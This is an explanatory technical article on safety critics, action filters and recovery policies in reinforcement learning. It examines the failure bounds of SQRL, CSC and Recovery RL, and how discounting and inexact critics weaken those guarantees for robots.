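# Safety critics and recovery policies in reinforcement learning: failure bounds that depend on accurate risk estimates

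## How a safety critic and a recovery policy work

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. On a physical machine, some errors cause damage. The agent therefore also learns a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action in a given situation. When the estimate is too high, the agent withholds the action and switches to a recovery policy, a second behaviour that learns to lower the estimated risk.

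Three papers from 2020 established the basic approach. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues) introduced safety Q-functions (SQRL). *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues) trained a critic to overestimate risk (CSC). *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues) paired the critic with a separate recovery policy. The protection each method gives depends on how accurately its critic estimates risk.

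### A robot beside a drop

A small wheeled robot has to drive along a ledge to a charging station, with a drop on its left. Its *state* is everything that matters for the next decision, which here means its distance from the edge, speed and heading. An *action* is one steering and speed command. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action or, more often, into a set of probabilities from which the robot draws an action. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, such as one point for every ten centimetres gained. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot arrives, runs out of time or falls.

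A *value function* gives the total reward that the robot can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards counting a little less for each step of delay. Q(s,a) is the value when the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Values depend on the policy, so a state twenty centimetres from the edge has a higher value for a robot that steers steadily than for one that jitters.

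The robot's only information about the drop is a *binary failure signal*, c, which is 1 once the robot has gone over the edge and 0 otherwise. A wheel hanging halfway over still gives 0. The signal is crude but easy to supply. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that anyone can see that a robot has fallen, but the conditions that lead to a fall are hard to write down in advance.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a large number of points for falling. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, saw the drawback: the trained policy will generally avoid the drop, but the designer does not know how large the remaining probability of a fall is. They therefore kept reward and risk apart and put a limit on the risk. In the notation of CSC, with χ for the limit, the constrained problem is:

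maximise the expected total reward of the policy, subject to P(failure during an episode) ≤ χ

A failure ends the episode, so each episode contains at most one, and the expected number of failures equals the probability of failing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) relies on the same identity. Reinforcement learning methods already estimate expected sums, so they can estimate this probability by learning a value function with c in place of the reward.

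With χ = 0.01, the limit allows the robot to fall in an average of one run per hundred, and a fall could happen in the first run.

### Why safety during training is harder

Safety during training is a stricter requirement than safety of the final policy alone. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it to mean that every policy the agent executes during training must meet the limit, including the early ones, which have learned almost nothing. Many methods for constrained problems do not attempt this. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a large family of methods in which the agent may explore any state and action, and safety enters only through the training objective. Such agents usually become safer, but they can be unsafe during training, especially at the start.

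Part of the trouble is exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that common exploration rules pick actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically, and so do nothing to avoid danger. More systematic exploration could be more dangerous. For example, a robot that only wobbles after one random step to the left falls over when it tests moving left for ten steps.

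A safety critic learns what is dangerous from failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent trained purely online with only a binary safety signal cannot avoid all failures. The 2020 methods SQRL and Recovery RL can get some of these failures from other sources. SQRL first trains in a setting where falls are tolerable, such as a simulator, and Recovery RL starts from recorded examples of violations.

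### The critic's recursion

One could measure the risk of an action by trying it a thousand times and counting the falls. The critic avoids this by using its own estimates for the next step:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here Q measures risk, so high values are bad. If s is a failure state, then c = 1, the second term disappears, and Q is 1. Otherwise, Q is the safety discount γ, a factor below 1, times the average of Q over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy would choose there. Both SQRL and Recovery RL use this recursion.

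Suppose the robot is 20 centimetres from the edge, the action is "steer slightly left", and γ = 0.9. With probability 0.1, a wheel slips and the robot falls, which has value 1. With probability 0.9, it ends up 10 centimetres from the edge. There, its policy steers away with probability 0.8 and keeps left with probability 0.2. Steering away has a risk of 0.05, and keeping left has a risk of 0.60.

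- Average risk at 10 centimetres: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16
- Average over both outcomes: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.244
- After the discount: 0.9 × 0.244 ≈ 0.22

This calculation is called a backup because it carries information about a later state back to an earlier one. Repeated backups let a critic assign a high risk estimate to an action whose harm comes much later. Such delays are common on real machines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes walking robots in which a slight scuff of the foot leads to an unrecoverable state several steps later.

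Because of the discount, even a perfectly computed value may understate the danger. If the robot is certain to fall in ten steps, the recursion gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, not 1. Geibel and Wysotzki noted that discounted risk can never exceed the true probability.

The estimate also depends on which policy chooses the robot's later actions. If a safeguard stops the robot from keeping left at 10 centimetres, so that it always steers away, the same backup gives 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.13. SQRL and Recovery RL therefore train the critic on the executed policy, meaning what the robot does after the safeguard has acted, rather than on what the task policy (the one that pursues reward) proposes. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that in data from a reckless early policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless ones came after it.

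### Where the error comes from

If there are only a few dozen states, a table can hold a risk value for each pair of state and action. The robot's distances and speeds vary continuously, so it almost never meets exactly the same state twice, and a neural network replaces the table. The network takes s and a as input and outputs a risk estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights to move this estimate towards the right-hand side of the recursion, usually by reducing the squared difference between the two.

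The network never sees that right-hand side in full, however. It sees recorded transitions: one state, one action, one outcome. If training also draws a single next action, the target in the example is 0.9 when the wheel slipped, and 0.045 or 0.54 when it did not. No single record gives 0.22. The network gets there only by averaging over many similar transitions, and the numbers 0.05 and 0.60 are themselves estimates from the same kind of network, with their own errors. (To keep the targets from shifting at every update, both methods compute them with a delayed copy of the network.)

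Failures are also scarce in the training data, and they become scarcer as the policy improves. Ju and colleagues warn that the predictor then forgets the failures it saw earlier, so they store unsafe transitions separately and keep replaying them.

### What happens to a rejected action

An action filter compares the critic's output with a threshold, ε, and lets the robot execute the action if Q(s,a) ≤ ε. The threshold applies to one proposed action in one state, whereas the limit χ applies to a whole episode. With ε = 0.2, the filter blocks the robot above from steering left at 20 centimetres, so the robot needs a different action.

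When the critic rejects an action, CSC draws another from the same policy. The implementation makes up to 100 draws and selects the action with the lowest estimated risk. If none falls below the threshold, the robot still executes the least risky one.

SQRL masks rejected actions by setting their probability to zero and scaling up the rest. If the policy would choose left, straight and right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking "left" raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. In principle, redrawing until an action passes gives the same probabilities. Both rules can therefore select only actions that the task policy might have chosen anyway. If the policy gives acceptable actions a total probability of only 1%, 100 draws will miss them all about 37% of the time.

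Recovery RL hands control to the recovery policy, which is trained to minimise the critic's value. The robot can then brake or swerve in ways the task policy would rarely propose. But the filter does not check the recovery action against the threshold, so the handover helps only if the recovery policy has learned well, and it learns from the same critic.

### False-safe errors and false alarms

The filter can make two kinds of error. In a *false-safe error*, the critic rates a risky action below the threshold, and the robot executes it. In a *false alarm*, the critic rates an acceptable action above the threshold, and the robot does something else. A modest mistake in the risk estimate can cause either error. If the critic in the example estimated the risk of keeping left at 10 centimetres as 0.30 instead of 0.60, the backup would give 0.17 instead of 0.22, and the filter would let the robot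 steer towards the edge.

False alarms hinder progress, since a robot that is never allowed near the edge may never reach the charger. They can also persist, because the robot does not try the forbidden action and so collects no direct evidence that it was harmless. When the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the robot can try it, and any resulting falls are evidence of the error.

Some systems avoid false-safe errors by checking each action against a model of the machine and its surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues survey methods that compute every state an action could lead to and execute the action only if all of those states are safe. These methods may reject harmless actions, but they never pass an unsafe one if the model covers everything the real system can do. Learned critics are attractive where nobody has such a model, but they can make both kinds of error. Keswani, Kumar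 and colleagues (2026) use a related kind of critic in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. It estimates the worst violation still to come if the agent behaves as safely as it can from then on. To reduce the effect of approximation error, they train two such critics and use the higher estimate. An action then passes only if both critics rate it as safe, which guards against false-safe errors but causes more false alarms.

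Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found that high thresholds let the agent cover more of the space but led to very poor safety.

### Precursors

Most of these parts existed well before 2020. In 2001, Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state, and a 2005 paper by Geibel and Wysotzki turned it into a second value function. Their algorithm ranked actions by a weighted difference, ξ times value minus risk, rather than filtering them. It started with ξ = 0 and raised ξ until the risk in some state crossed the limit. They tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with error cells along two sides, one goal beside those cells and another farther away. Each move went astray with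 probability 0.21, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy that maximized only reward scored 0.46 on average but exceeded the limit in two cells, while the most cautious policy scored 0.442 and never exceeded it. The algorithm settled on a policy between the two that kept every cell within the limit. It stored all values in a table, so this test did not involve the errors of a neural network.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues had the agent check each action before taking it. Their example was a simulated gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but also causes humming that can damage the machine. A safety function estimated the worst reward that would follow if the agent took an action and a backup policy then took over. The difficult states were those they called supercritical, where the current reward looks fine but no policy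 can guarantee to avoid damage. The extreme case is a point of no return, from which no available action can still avoid failure. Neither of their two experiments caused damage, but the one whose backup policy came from just 324 recorded transitions explored less, because a weak backup policy made the safety function rule out actions unnecessarily early. They left open how to estimate the safety function's error.

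*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to deep neural networks. It trained a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returned the agent to its starting position. Before each forward action, the agent checked the reset policy's value for that action, where high now means good. If the value fell below a minimum, the reset policy took control. In one test, similar to the robot on the ledge, a simulated cheetah ran along a cliff, and a person would have to put it back if it fell. The method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and reached a higher final reward. The value estimates could be poor in unfamiliar states, so the agent used an ensemble of separately initialised networks. With a single network, it failed to learn a puck-pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

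SQRL dropped the reset policy, and its critic predicts failure directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues kept the handover to a second policy but considered a full return to the start impractical or inefficient, so their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that the critic rates as safe.

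## What an exact critic would guarantee

A critic is exact for a particular policy if its value for every state and action equals the true discounted probability that the policy goes on to fail. An exact critic allows a very short safety proof, but the proof limits only discounted failures, and that limit can hold even when most episodes end in failure.

### The ideal bound

Let π̄ be the executed policy. A run that fails after τ steps gets a score of γ^τ, and a run without a failure gets 0. If the critic is exact for π̄, then Q(s,a) is the average score over runs that start with action a in state s and then follow π̄.

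In the starting state s₀, the filter executes only actions with Q(s₀,a) ≤ ε. The discounted failure probability of the whole run is the average of Q(s₀,a) over those actions, and an average of numbers no larger than ε is no larger than ε:

γ·P(τ = 1) + γ²·P(τ = 2) + γ³·P(τ = 3) + … ≤ ε

The argument uses only the first action because that action's exact value already accounts for everything the executed policy does later. Thananjeyan and colleagues state the Recovery RL constraint in this form, for the first state and action alone. SQRL's theorem bounds the same discounted sum under further assumptions.

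The sum also gives a limit on the ordinary probability of failure. Every failure within the first T steps has a weight of at least γ^T, so:

P(failure within T steps) ≤ ε / γ^T

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the chance of failing within 30 steps is at most 13.5%. With γ = 0.7 and the same ε, the bound exceeds 1 from the seventh step onward, so it gives no guarantee.

### The filter changes the values it relies on

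The proof needs a critic that is exact for the executed policy, but the executed policy depends on the critic. In SQRL's appendix, Srinivasan and colleagues define the executed policy as the task policy with some actions masked, and they choose which actions to mask using the masked policy's own failure probabilities. Recovery RL has the same circular dependence because its handover rule uses the critic of a policy that includes the handovers.

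Sometimes no filter is consistent with its own values. Suppose the ledge has a narrow stretch where the robot can press on or turn back. Pressing on tips it over the edge with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it on the narrow stretch. Turning back ends the danger for good. The task policy presses on 90% of the time. As before, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2.

- If the filter allows pressing on, the robot will usually do it again, and the value solves Q = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × Q). This gives 0.33, so the filter should block the action.
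- If the filter blocks pressing on, a robot that did it once would turn back at the next step. The value is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the filter should allow the action.

A critic and a filter that update in turn could swing between these two answers forever.

The loop disappears if the episode has a fixed last step and the state includes the number of steps left. Nothing comes after the last step, so one can compute its values and set its filter first, then work backwards.

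The bound also holds if the critic is exact for the unfiltered task policy. Masking removes the actions with the highest values, so it never raises the average value in any state. By the policy improvement theorem, the true values of the executed policy are then no higher than the critic's. In the example, this critic assigns a value of 0.33 to pressing on, so the filter blocks it and the robot turns back. The bound holds, but the block is a false alarm, since pressing on once would have been acceptable.

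SQRL's code resembles this second solution. Srinivasan and colleagues collect data with the filtered policy, but they compute the training target with a next action drawn from the unfiltered one. They used the unfiltered policy for the target because, early in training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected too many safe ones.

### What discounting lets through

With SQRL's default settings, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has the value 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.082, which is below ε, so the filter accepts the action. One step later the value is 0.118 and the filter rejects every action, but the failure was already unavoidable. Recovery RL's Maze task, where an agent must steer through corridors without touching a wall, uses γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15. There the filter accepts an action even when failure is certain in three steps, because 0.5³ = 0.125.

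A late warning does no harm if the agent can still stop in time. For a slow vehicle that can stop within two steps, it makes little difference that the critic looks only six steps ahead. The danger is greatest when failure becomes unavoidable long before it happens, as when a walking robot scuffs a foot.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves that the discounted value equals the ordinary probability of failing before a random stopping time, when each further step takes place with probability γ. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the chance of staying safe in the same way. With γ = 0.7, the imagined episode lasts 2.3 more steps on average, while real episodes in SQRL's experiments lasted between 30 and 500 steps. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), such averaged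 constraints are therefore necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run, although a suitable safety margin restores the guarantee up to a chosen horizon.

Discounting also lets small risks add up, even if the agent never enters a doomed state. Suppose that every step carries the same failure probability h. Then every state has the same value, and the recursion becomes Q = γ·(h + (1 − h)·Q), with the solution:

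Q = hγ / (1 − γ(1 − h))

For h = 0.045 and γ = 0.7, Q is 0.0315 / 0.3315 ≈ 0.095, so the filter accepts every action. But the chance of surviving 30 steps is 0.955³⁰ ≈ 0.25. About 75% of 30-step episodes therefore end in failure, even though the critic is exact and the discounted bound holds throughout.

The gap widens in longer episodes. SQRL's simulated four-legged robot walks for up to 500 steps. A 0.5% risk of falling at each step has a discounted value of about 0.012, far below the threshold, but over 500 steps the robot would fall in about 92% of episodes. These are worst cases that the filter would permit, not predictions of how a trained robot behaves.

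The table applies both calculations to the published settings. The last column gives the largest constant risk per step that still passes, ε(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − ε)). The Recovery RL settings are from its model-free version, whose recovery policy is a network trained directly on the critic's values.

| Method and task | γ | ε | Certain failure passes from | Its value there | Largest constant risk per step |
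|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 steps away | 0.082 | 4.8% |
| SQRL, crossing a bridge between lava pits | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6 steps away | 0.075 | 6.0% |
| Recovery RL, Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6 steps away | 0.262 | 10.7% |
| Recovery RL, Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 4 steps away | 0.179 | 13.5% |
| Recovery RL, Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 steps away | 0.125 | 17.6% |
| Recovery RL, lifting a block out of a group | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 steps away | 0.237 | 11.1% |
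| Recovery RL, the same with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 7 steps away | 0.321 | 9.5% |
| Recovery RL, physical robot arm | 0.55 | 0.05 | 6 steps away | 0.028 | 4.3% |

So a threshold of 0.1 in these methods does not mean that the agent fails in at most 10% of episodes. Both teams tuned the discount γ and the threshold together for each task, and they had reasons to keep γ low. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics for the navigation tasks, they saw that a large γ spread high values over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

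In CSC, by contrast, Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the probability of failure without a discount, but γ enters their threshold, ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂), where V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05, which they use as an example, and no recent failures, ε is only 0.0005. Their episodes last 500 steps. An exact critic with the same discount would assign a value of 0.0066 to an action certain to lead to failure 500 steps later, so the filter would block that action.

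However, discounting never turns a positive risk into zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the probability of safely reaching a base region, showing that the discounted and undiscounted values are positive in exactly the same states. Discounting would therefore not affect a threshold of exactly zero, but most useful actions on a real machine carry some risk, so that threshold would rule them out.

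### A critic of yesterday's policy

An exact critic without a discount would measure the risk accumulated over all remaining steps. For the policy with a 4.5% risk per step, its value would be 0.75 at the first of 30 steps, and the filter would reject the action. But this works only if the critic evaluates the policy that is running now.

Suppose a careful policy sometimes took one shortcut with a 5% chance of a fall, but never a second, and otherwise stayed well away from the edge. An undiscounted critic that is exact for taking the shortcut and then following this policy gives the shortcut a value of 0.05. Training for reward then produces a new policy that takes a shortcut at every step. The old critic still gives each shortcut a value of 0.05, which is correct only if the robot takes no more shortcuts afterward, so each one passes a threshold of 0.1. Over 30 steps, the robot falls with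 probability 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

This can happen whenever the task policy changes faster than the critic. It also matters for SQRL, which carries a critic from pre-training into a new task. SQRL's theorem rules out this example by assuming that any step that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above ε. CSC instead keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which limits how much the risk can change.

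Some methods deliberately use the critic of a more careful policy. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy to be as safe as possible, and their filter estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action once and then hands over to the backup. To limit the total accepted risk, they set a separate threshold for each step, and the thresholds must sum to at most ε. For an episode of T steps, each threshold can be ε/T. With ε = 0.1 and T = 30, the limit per step is about 0.0033, so the filter would reject the 5% shortcut even once.

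Without such a schedule, limits on single steps only weakly limit the total risk. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up guarantees for successive stretches of driving, so its bound grows in proportion to time. In the shortcut example, the same addition gives 30 × 5% = 150%, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 100%.

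A fixed schedule wastes any risk allowance the agent doesn't use, whereas a more flexible filter tracks the remaining budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a limit at each step can be equivalent to a limit on the total if each step's limit is the remaining budget. *ProSh* (2025) adds such a budget to the state, defined as the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. If the budget is 0.1 and there is no discount, taking two shortcuts that each carry a 5% risk uses it up.

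With a discount, the account has the same weakness as the critic. The survey's formula divides the unspent budget by γ after each step because later costs count for less. At γ = 0.7, an unspent budget of 0.1 grows to 1.21 after seven steps. From then on, the budget allows a failure, which has a cost of 1.

Even a filter with perfect knowledge and a memory of past steps has to make a trade-off. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which are filters that use a known model of the environment. It first considers a common type that blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable failure probability by more than a set factor. In a small example, an agent can take two risky actions that the shield allows and exceed the limit on the total probability of failure. Whether the second action is acceptable depends on whether the agent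 has already taken the first.

They then prove that no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in either of two rooms, each room has one fatal action and one safe one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the policy that always fails breaks the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was safe.

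### Conditions for a plain failure probability

The short proof does give an ordinary bound, P(failure during the episode) ≤ ε, under three conditions.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the critic's value is the probability of a future violation, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, over T steps, a policy that satisfies a constraint on discounted cost can exceed the intended failure probability δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which vanishes at γ = 1. Removing this excess for a smaller γ requires a stricter threshold, with the discounted sum of failures held to δγ^T. For δ = 0.1 and T = 30, the threshold is about 0.074 at γ = 0.99 but 0.000002 at γ = 0.7, which is far too small for a neural network to estimate reliably.

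Dropping the discount makes the critic harder to learn. For a robot parked safely away from the edge, the recursion without a discount becomes Q = Q, which any number satisfies. With γ below 1, the only solution is 0. Goodall and Belardinelli use what they call eventual discounting, which counts all violations equally however late they occur, and they prove that minimising this cost yields the safest possible policy. Their guarantees apply to problems small enough to store in a table.

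**The critic must be exact for the executed policy.** It must describe the policy as it is now, including what the agent does when the filter rejects an action. A critic whose risk estimates are never too low would also suffice, such as one that is exact for the current task policy before masking.

**An acceptable action in every reachable state.** SQRL's masking rule divides by the total probability of the acceptable actions, so it is undefined in states that have none. The bound holds from the start if the first action passes the filter and the critic accounts for whatever fallback the agent uses later. For the bound to hold again from each later state, some action must pass there too. The filter cannot ensure this by itself. For example, an action with an exact value of 0.05 may lead to firm ground with probability 0.95 and to a state where failure is unavoidable with probability 0.05.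 The filter correctly accepts this action, but if the robot reaches the second state, no later action will pass.

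## The SQRL bound and its assumption of an exact critic

Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL for a robot that practises where falls do little harm and then learns a new task where they do serious harm. They prove that every policy the robot executes throughout the new task has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. The proof requires four assumptions, including that the critic is exact.

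### Practice, then the new task

Pre-training can take place in a simulator, at low speed or with a person standing by. It alternates between two phases. In the first, the task policy acts without a filter for a number of steps while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, updates it. SAC trains the policy to vary its actions as well as to earn reward, so the robot tries many things, including dangerous ones. In the second, the robot runs a few episodes with the filter on, and the critic learns from these. They are stored in a small memory that holds mostly recent episodes, which seemed to give better estimates of the failure probability.

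In the filtered episodes, the robot looks for actions that the critic rates just below the threshold. With ε = 0.1 and candidates rated 0.02, 0.09 and 0.14, it takes the one rated 0.09. New data help most near the threshold, because even a small error there changes the filter's decision. Since the robot tries only actions rated below the threshold, it can expose actions wrongly rated safe but not false alarms.

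Srinivasan and colleagues also choose ε and γ during pre-training, because trying out bad settings on the new task would itself be unsafe.

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained policy and a new reward. At each step, the robot draws several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds ε and picks one of the rest, favouring those the task policy makes more likely. If no candidate passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode.

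The policy's training objective also gains a term:

ν·(ε − Q̂(s,a′))

Here Q̂ is the critic's estimate, a′ is an action that the unfiltered task policy proposes, and ν is a weight that grows when the risk of the proposed actions exceeds ε. The policy therefore learns to propose acceptable actions and relies less on the filter.

The fine-tuning algorithm in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper updates the policy, ν and the weight on varied actions, but not the critic. Elsewhere, however, they describe a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy, and in one comparison they credit online training of the critic with higher reward during fine-tuning. If the critic does stay fixed, its risk estimates still apply to the policy as it was when pre-training ended.

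### The assumptions and the theorem

In plain words, the four assumptions are:

- Exact critic: after pre-training, the critic's value equals the true discounted failure probability of the masked policy, for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- No small risks: if an action can lead to failure at the next step, it does so with a probability above ε.
- Coverage: the pre-training data include the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
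- A way to continue: in every safe state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

The last assumption is weaker than it looks. An action that ends in a fall 99% of the time satisfies it, because the action leads to a safe state the other 1% of the time. An exact critic would rate that action far above 0.1, so a state can meet the assumption and still have no action that passes the filter. The method actually needs the task policy to give some probability to an action rated below ε, a condition Srinivasan and colleagues state at the end of their proof.

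Theorem 1 comes in two versions. In the main text, it places every policy from fine-tuning in the set of policies that never choose an action rated ε or higher. The filter enforces this by construction wherever some action passes, even if the critic's ratings are nonsense. The version in the appendix makes a claim about actual failures. With c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on for the failure signal at each step, it states:

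E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] < ε

Corollary 1.1 extends this limit, with ≤ in place of <, to each of the successive policies that SQRL produces during fine-tuning.

The SQRL paper makes these assumptions for its analysis "but *not* in our experiments".

### The proof by contradiction

The appendix argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the masked policy starts in a safe state and has a discounted failure probability of ε or more. Then some runs fail, and each of them has a last action before the failure. The masked policy must give that action a positive probability.
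2. Because there are no small risks, the action leads directly to failure with a probability P above ε.
3. The true value of the action is at least γP, which the proof takes to be above ε. An exact critic outputs this true value, and coverage extends its accuracy to the states and actions of the new task.
4. But the mask gives zero probability to every action rated ε or higher, so the policy could not have taken this one. The assumption of a way to continue is meant to ensure that another action remains.

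Step 3 has a gap because P > ε does not imply γP > ε. With the default settings, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an action with a 12% chance of an immediate fall and no later risk has a value of 0.084, so the filter accepts it. To close the gap, the assumption would have to exclude direct failure probabilities up to ε/γ, or about 14%.

With that repair, and with an acceptable action in every state, the argument proves that the masked policy never fails, which is stronger than the theorem's claim that the failure probability stays below ε. Steps 2 to 4 do not assume that the failure probability reaches ε, so any failure leads to the contradiction. Every action that could directly cause a fall has a value above ε, so an exact critic detects it and the filter removes it.

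This is also how the theorem avoids the problem of accumulated risk. If each risk is either zero or above 10%, no policy can run a 4.5% risk at every step.

If the critic is exact for the current policy, the averaging argument that applies to any exact critic gives the bound without this assumption. The assumption matters when the critic is out of date. The chance of falling on the next step depends on the state and the action, not on what the policy does afterwards, so an old critic's value for the action is still at least γP even if a new policy proposes it.

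The corollary does not explicitly use this route. It assumes that each new policy is masked by a critic that is exact for that policy, whereas the printed algorithm keeps the old critic. Srinivasan and colleagues address this mismatch in a remark, claiming that masking works even for a policy trained separately from the critic because the masked policy will be at least as safe as the policy the critic was trained on. This is false when small risks exist, because a critic that is exact for a policy that takes one risky shortcut will also accept the same shortcut thirty times in a row.

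A critic that was exact in pre-training may also not be exact after the environment changes. The critic's target value uses the transition probabilities of the pre-training environment, and none of the four assumptions requires the new environment to have the same probabilities. In one experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues raise the friction under a walking robot's feet by 25% for fine-tuning. The states and actions may all have appeared in pre-training, but their outcomes are now different.

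### Small risks on the bridge

SQRL's own navigation task violates the assumption of no small risks. The task adapts a thought experiment from Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), in which a drunken spider can walk home across a narrow bridge or take a longer route around a lake. The spider may sway randomly to the left or right as it moves, so it does better to go around the lake, although it should take the bridge when sober. Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the lake with two lava pits and added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the agent's actions.

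If the sway is Gaussian, as in Kappen's version, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of falling on the next step depends on how far from the edge the intended step ends:

| Distance from the edge | Chance of falling on this step |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.15 | 6.7% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.13% |

The assumption allows only the top two rows, or a chance of exactly zero. But the probability falls smoothly as the agent moves away from the edge, so it passes through every value between 10% and zero. The same happens with any noise that has a continuous distribution. (One could try to rescue the assumption by applying it to each landing point separately, since a single exact point has zero probability under such noise. Step 2 of the proof would then fail, because it needs a probability above ε for the fall as a whole.)

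Ten steps at a distance of 0.20 add up to a 21% chance of falling. With this task's γ of 0.65, an exact critic would rate the first step at about 0.04 and accept it.

Another experiment in the paper also suggests that the task contains intermediate risks. With the noise raised to 0.2, the agent consistently walked around the pits at ε = 0.05 and crossed between them at ε = 0.2 over several trials. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that ε lets the user choose how much risk to accept. If every direct risk had been either zero or well above 0.2, an exact critic would have blocked the same actions at both thresholds, so the different paths point to risks between the two thresholds or to errors in the critic.

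### What the implementation changes

SQRL's critic is meant to estimate the risk of a policy that the critic itself filters. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) call this self-referential in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* and note that the implementation needed corrections. One is the small memory of recent filtered episodes. The other is using the unfiltered policy in the training targets, which Srinivasan and colleagues did to make the early critic less pessimistic.

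It is not obvious why this should help, because masking removes the actions with the highest estimated risk, and putting them back should raise the targets and make the critic more pessimistic. One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is the search for actions just below the threshold. Suppose most actions in a safe state have an estimated risk of 0.01. If the next action came from that search, its estimated risk could be close to 0.1 and the target close to 0.07. An action drawn from the ordinary task policy would usually give a target of 0.007.

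The critic's training target is no longer the value that the theorem assumes. The bound would still hold if the critic were exact for the unfiltered policy, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that.

Two other groups have tested SQRL's learning rule in settings where they could determine which states are safe. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) used two small problems with known solutions. In one, a controller must keep a particle between two boundaries by accelerating left or right. In the other, a car moving at constant speed must steer into a circle. Both problems are deterministic and the critic evaluated the best possible controller, so the critic's output should have been exactly 0 in every safe state. The training data came from a random policy.

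The rule did reasonably well on the particle but not on the car. Even for the particle, the classification depended heavily on the cut-off, so the researchers instead scored how well the critic ranked the states. A good ranking is not enough for a filter with a fixed threshold. A critic that outputs half of each true value ranks every action correctly, but at ε = 0.1 it accepts actions whose true value is almost 0.2. The researchers tested the learning rule alone, without SQRL's filtered data collection, so the results show how hard the values are to learn, not how the full method performs.

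Fontanari and colleagues trained a critic for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a fixed policy, using the same kind of failure signal as SQRL but no discount. They ran 4,000 simulations from each test state and counted a state as safe if the robot succeeded at least 99% of the time. About 24% of the states were safe, but the critic classified all of these as unsafe. They explain that failure was the only outcome with a fixed label, so training pushed every estimate towards failure. SQRL's discount counteracts this effect.

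### The experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with plain SAC and four other methods for safe or risk-averse learning, all with the same pre-training procedure. In the navigation task, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls about 1% of the time.

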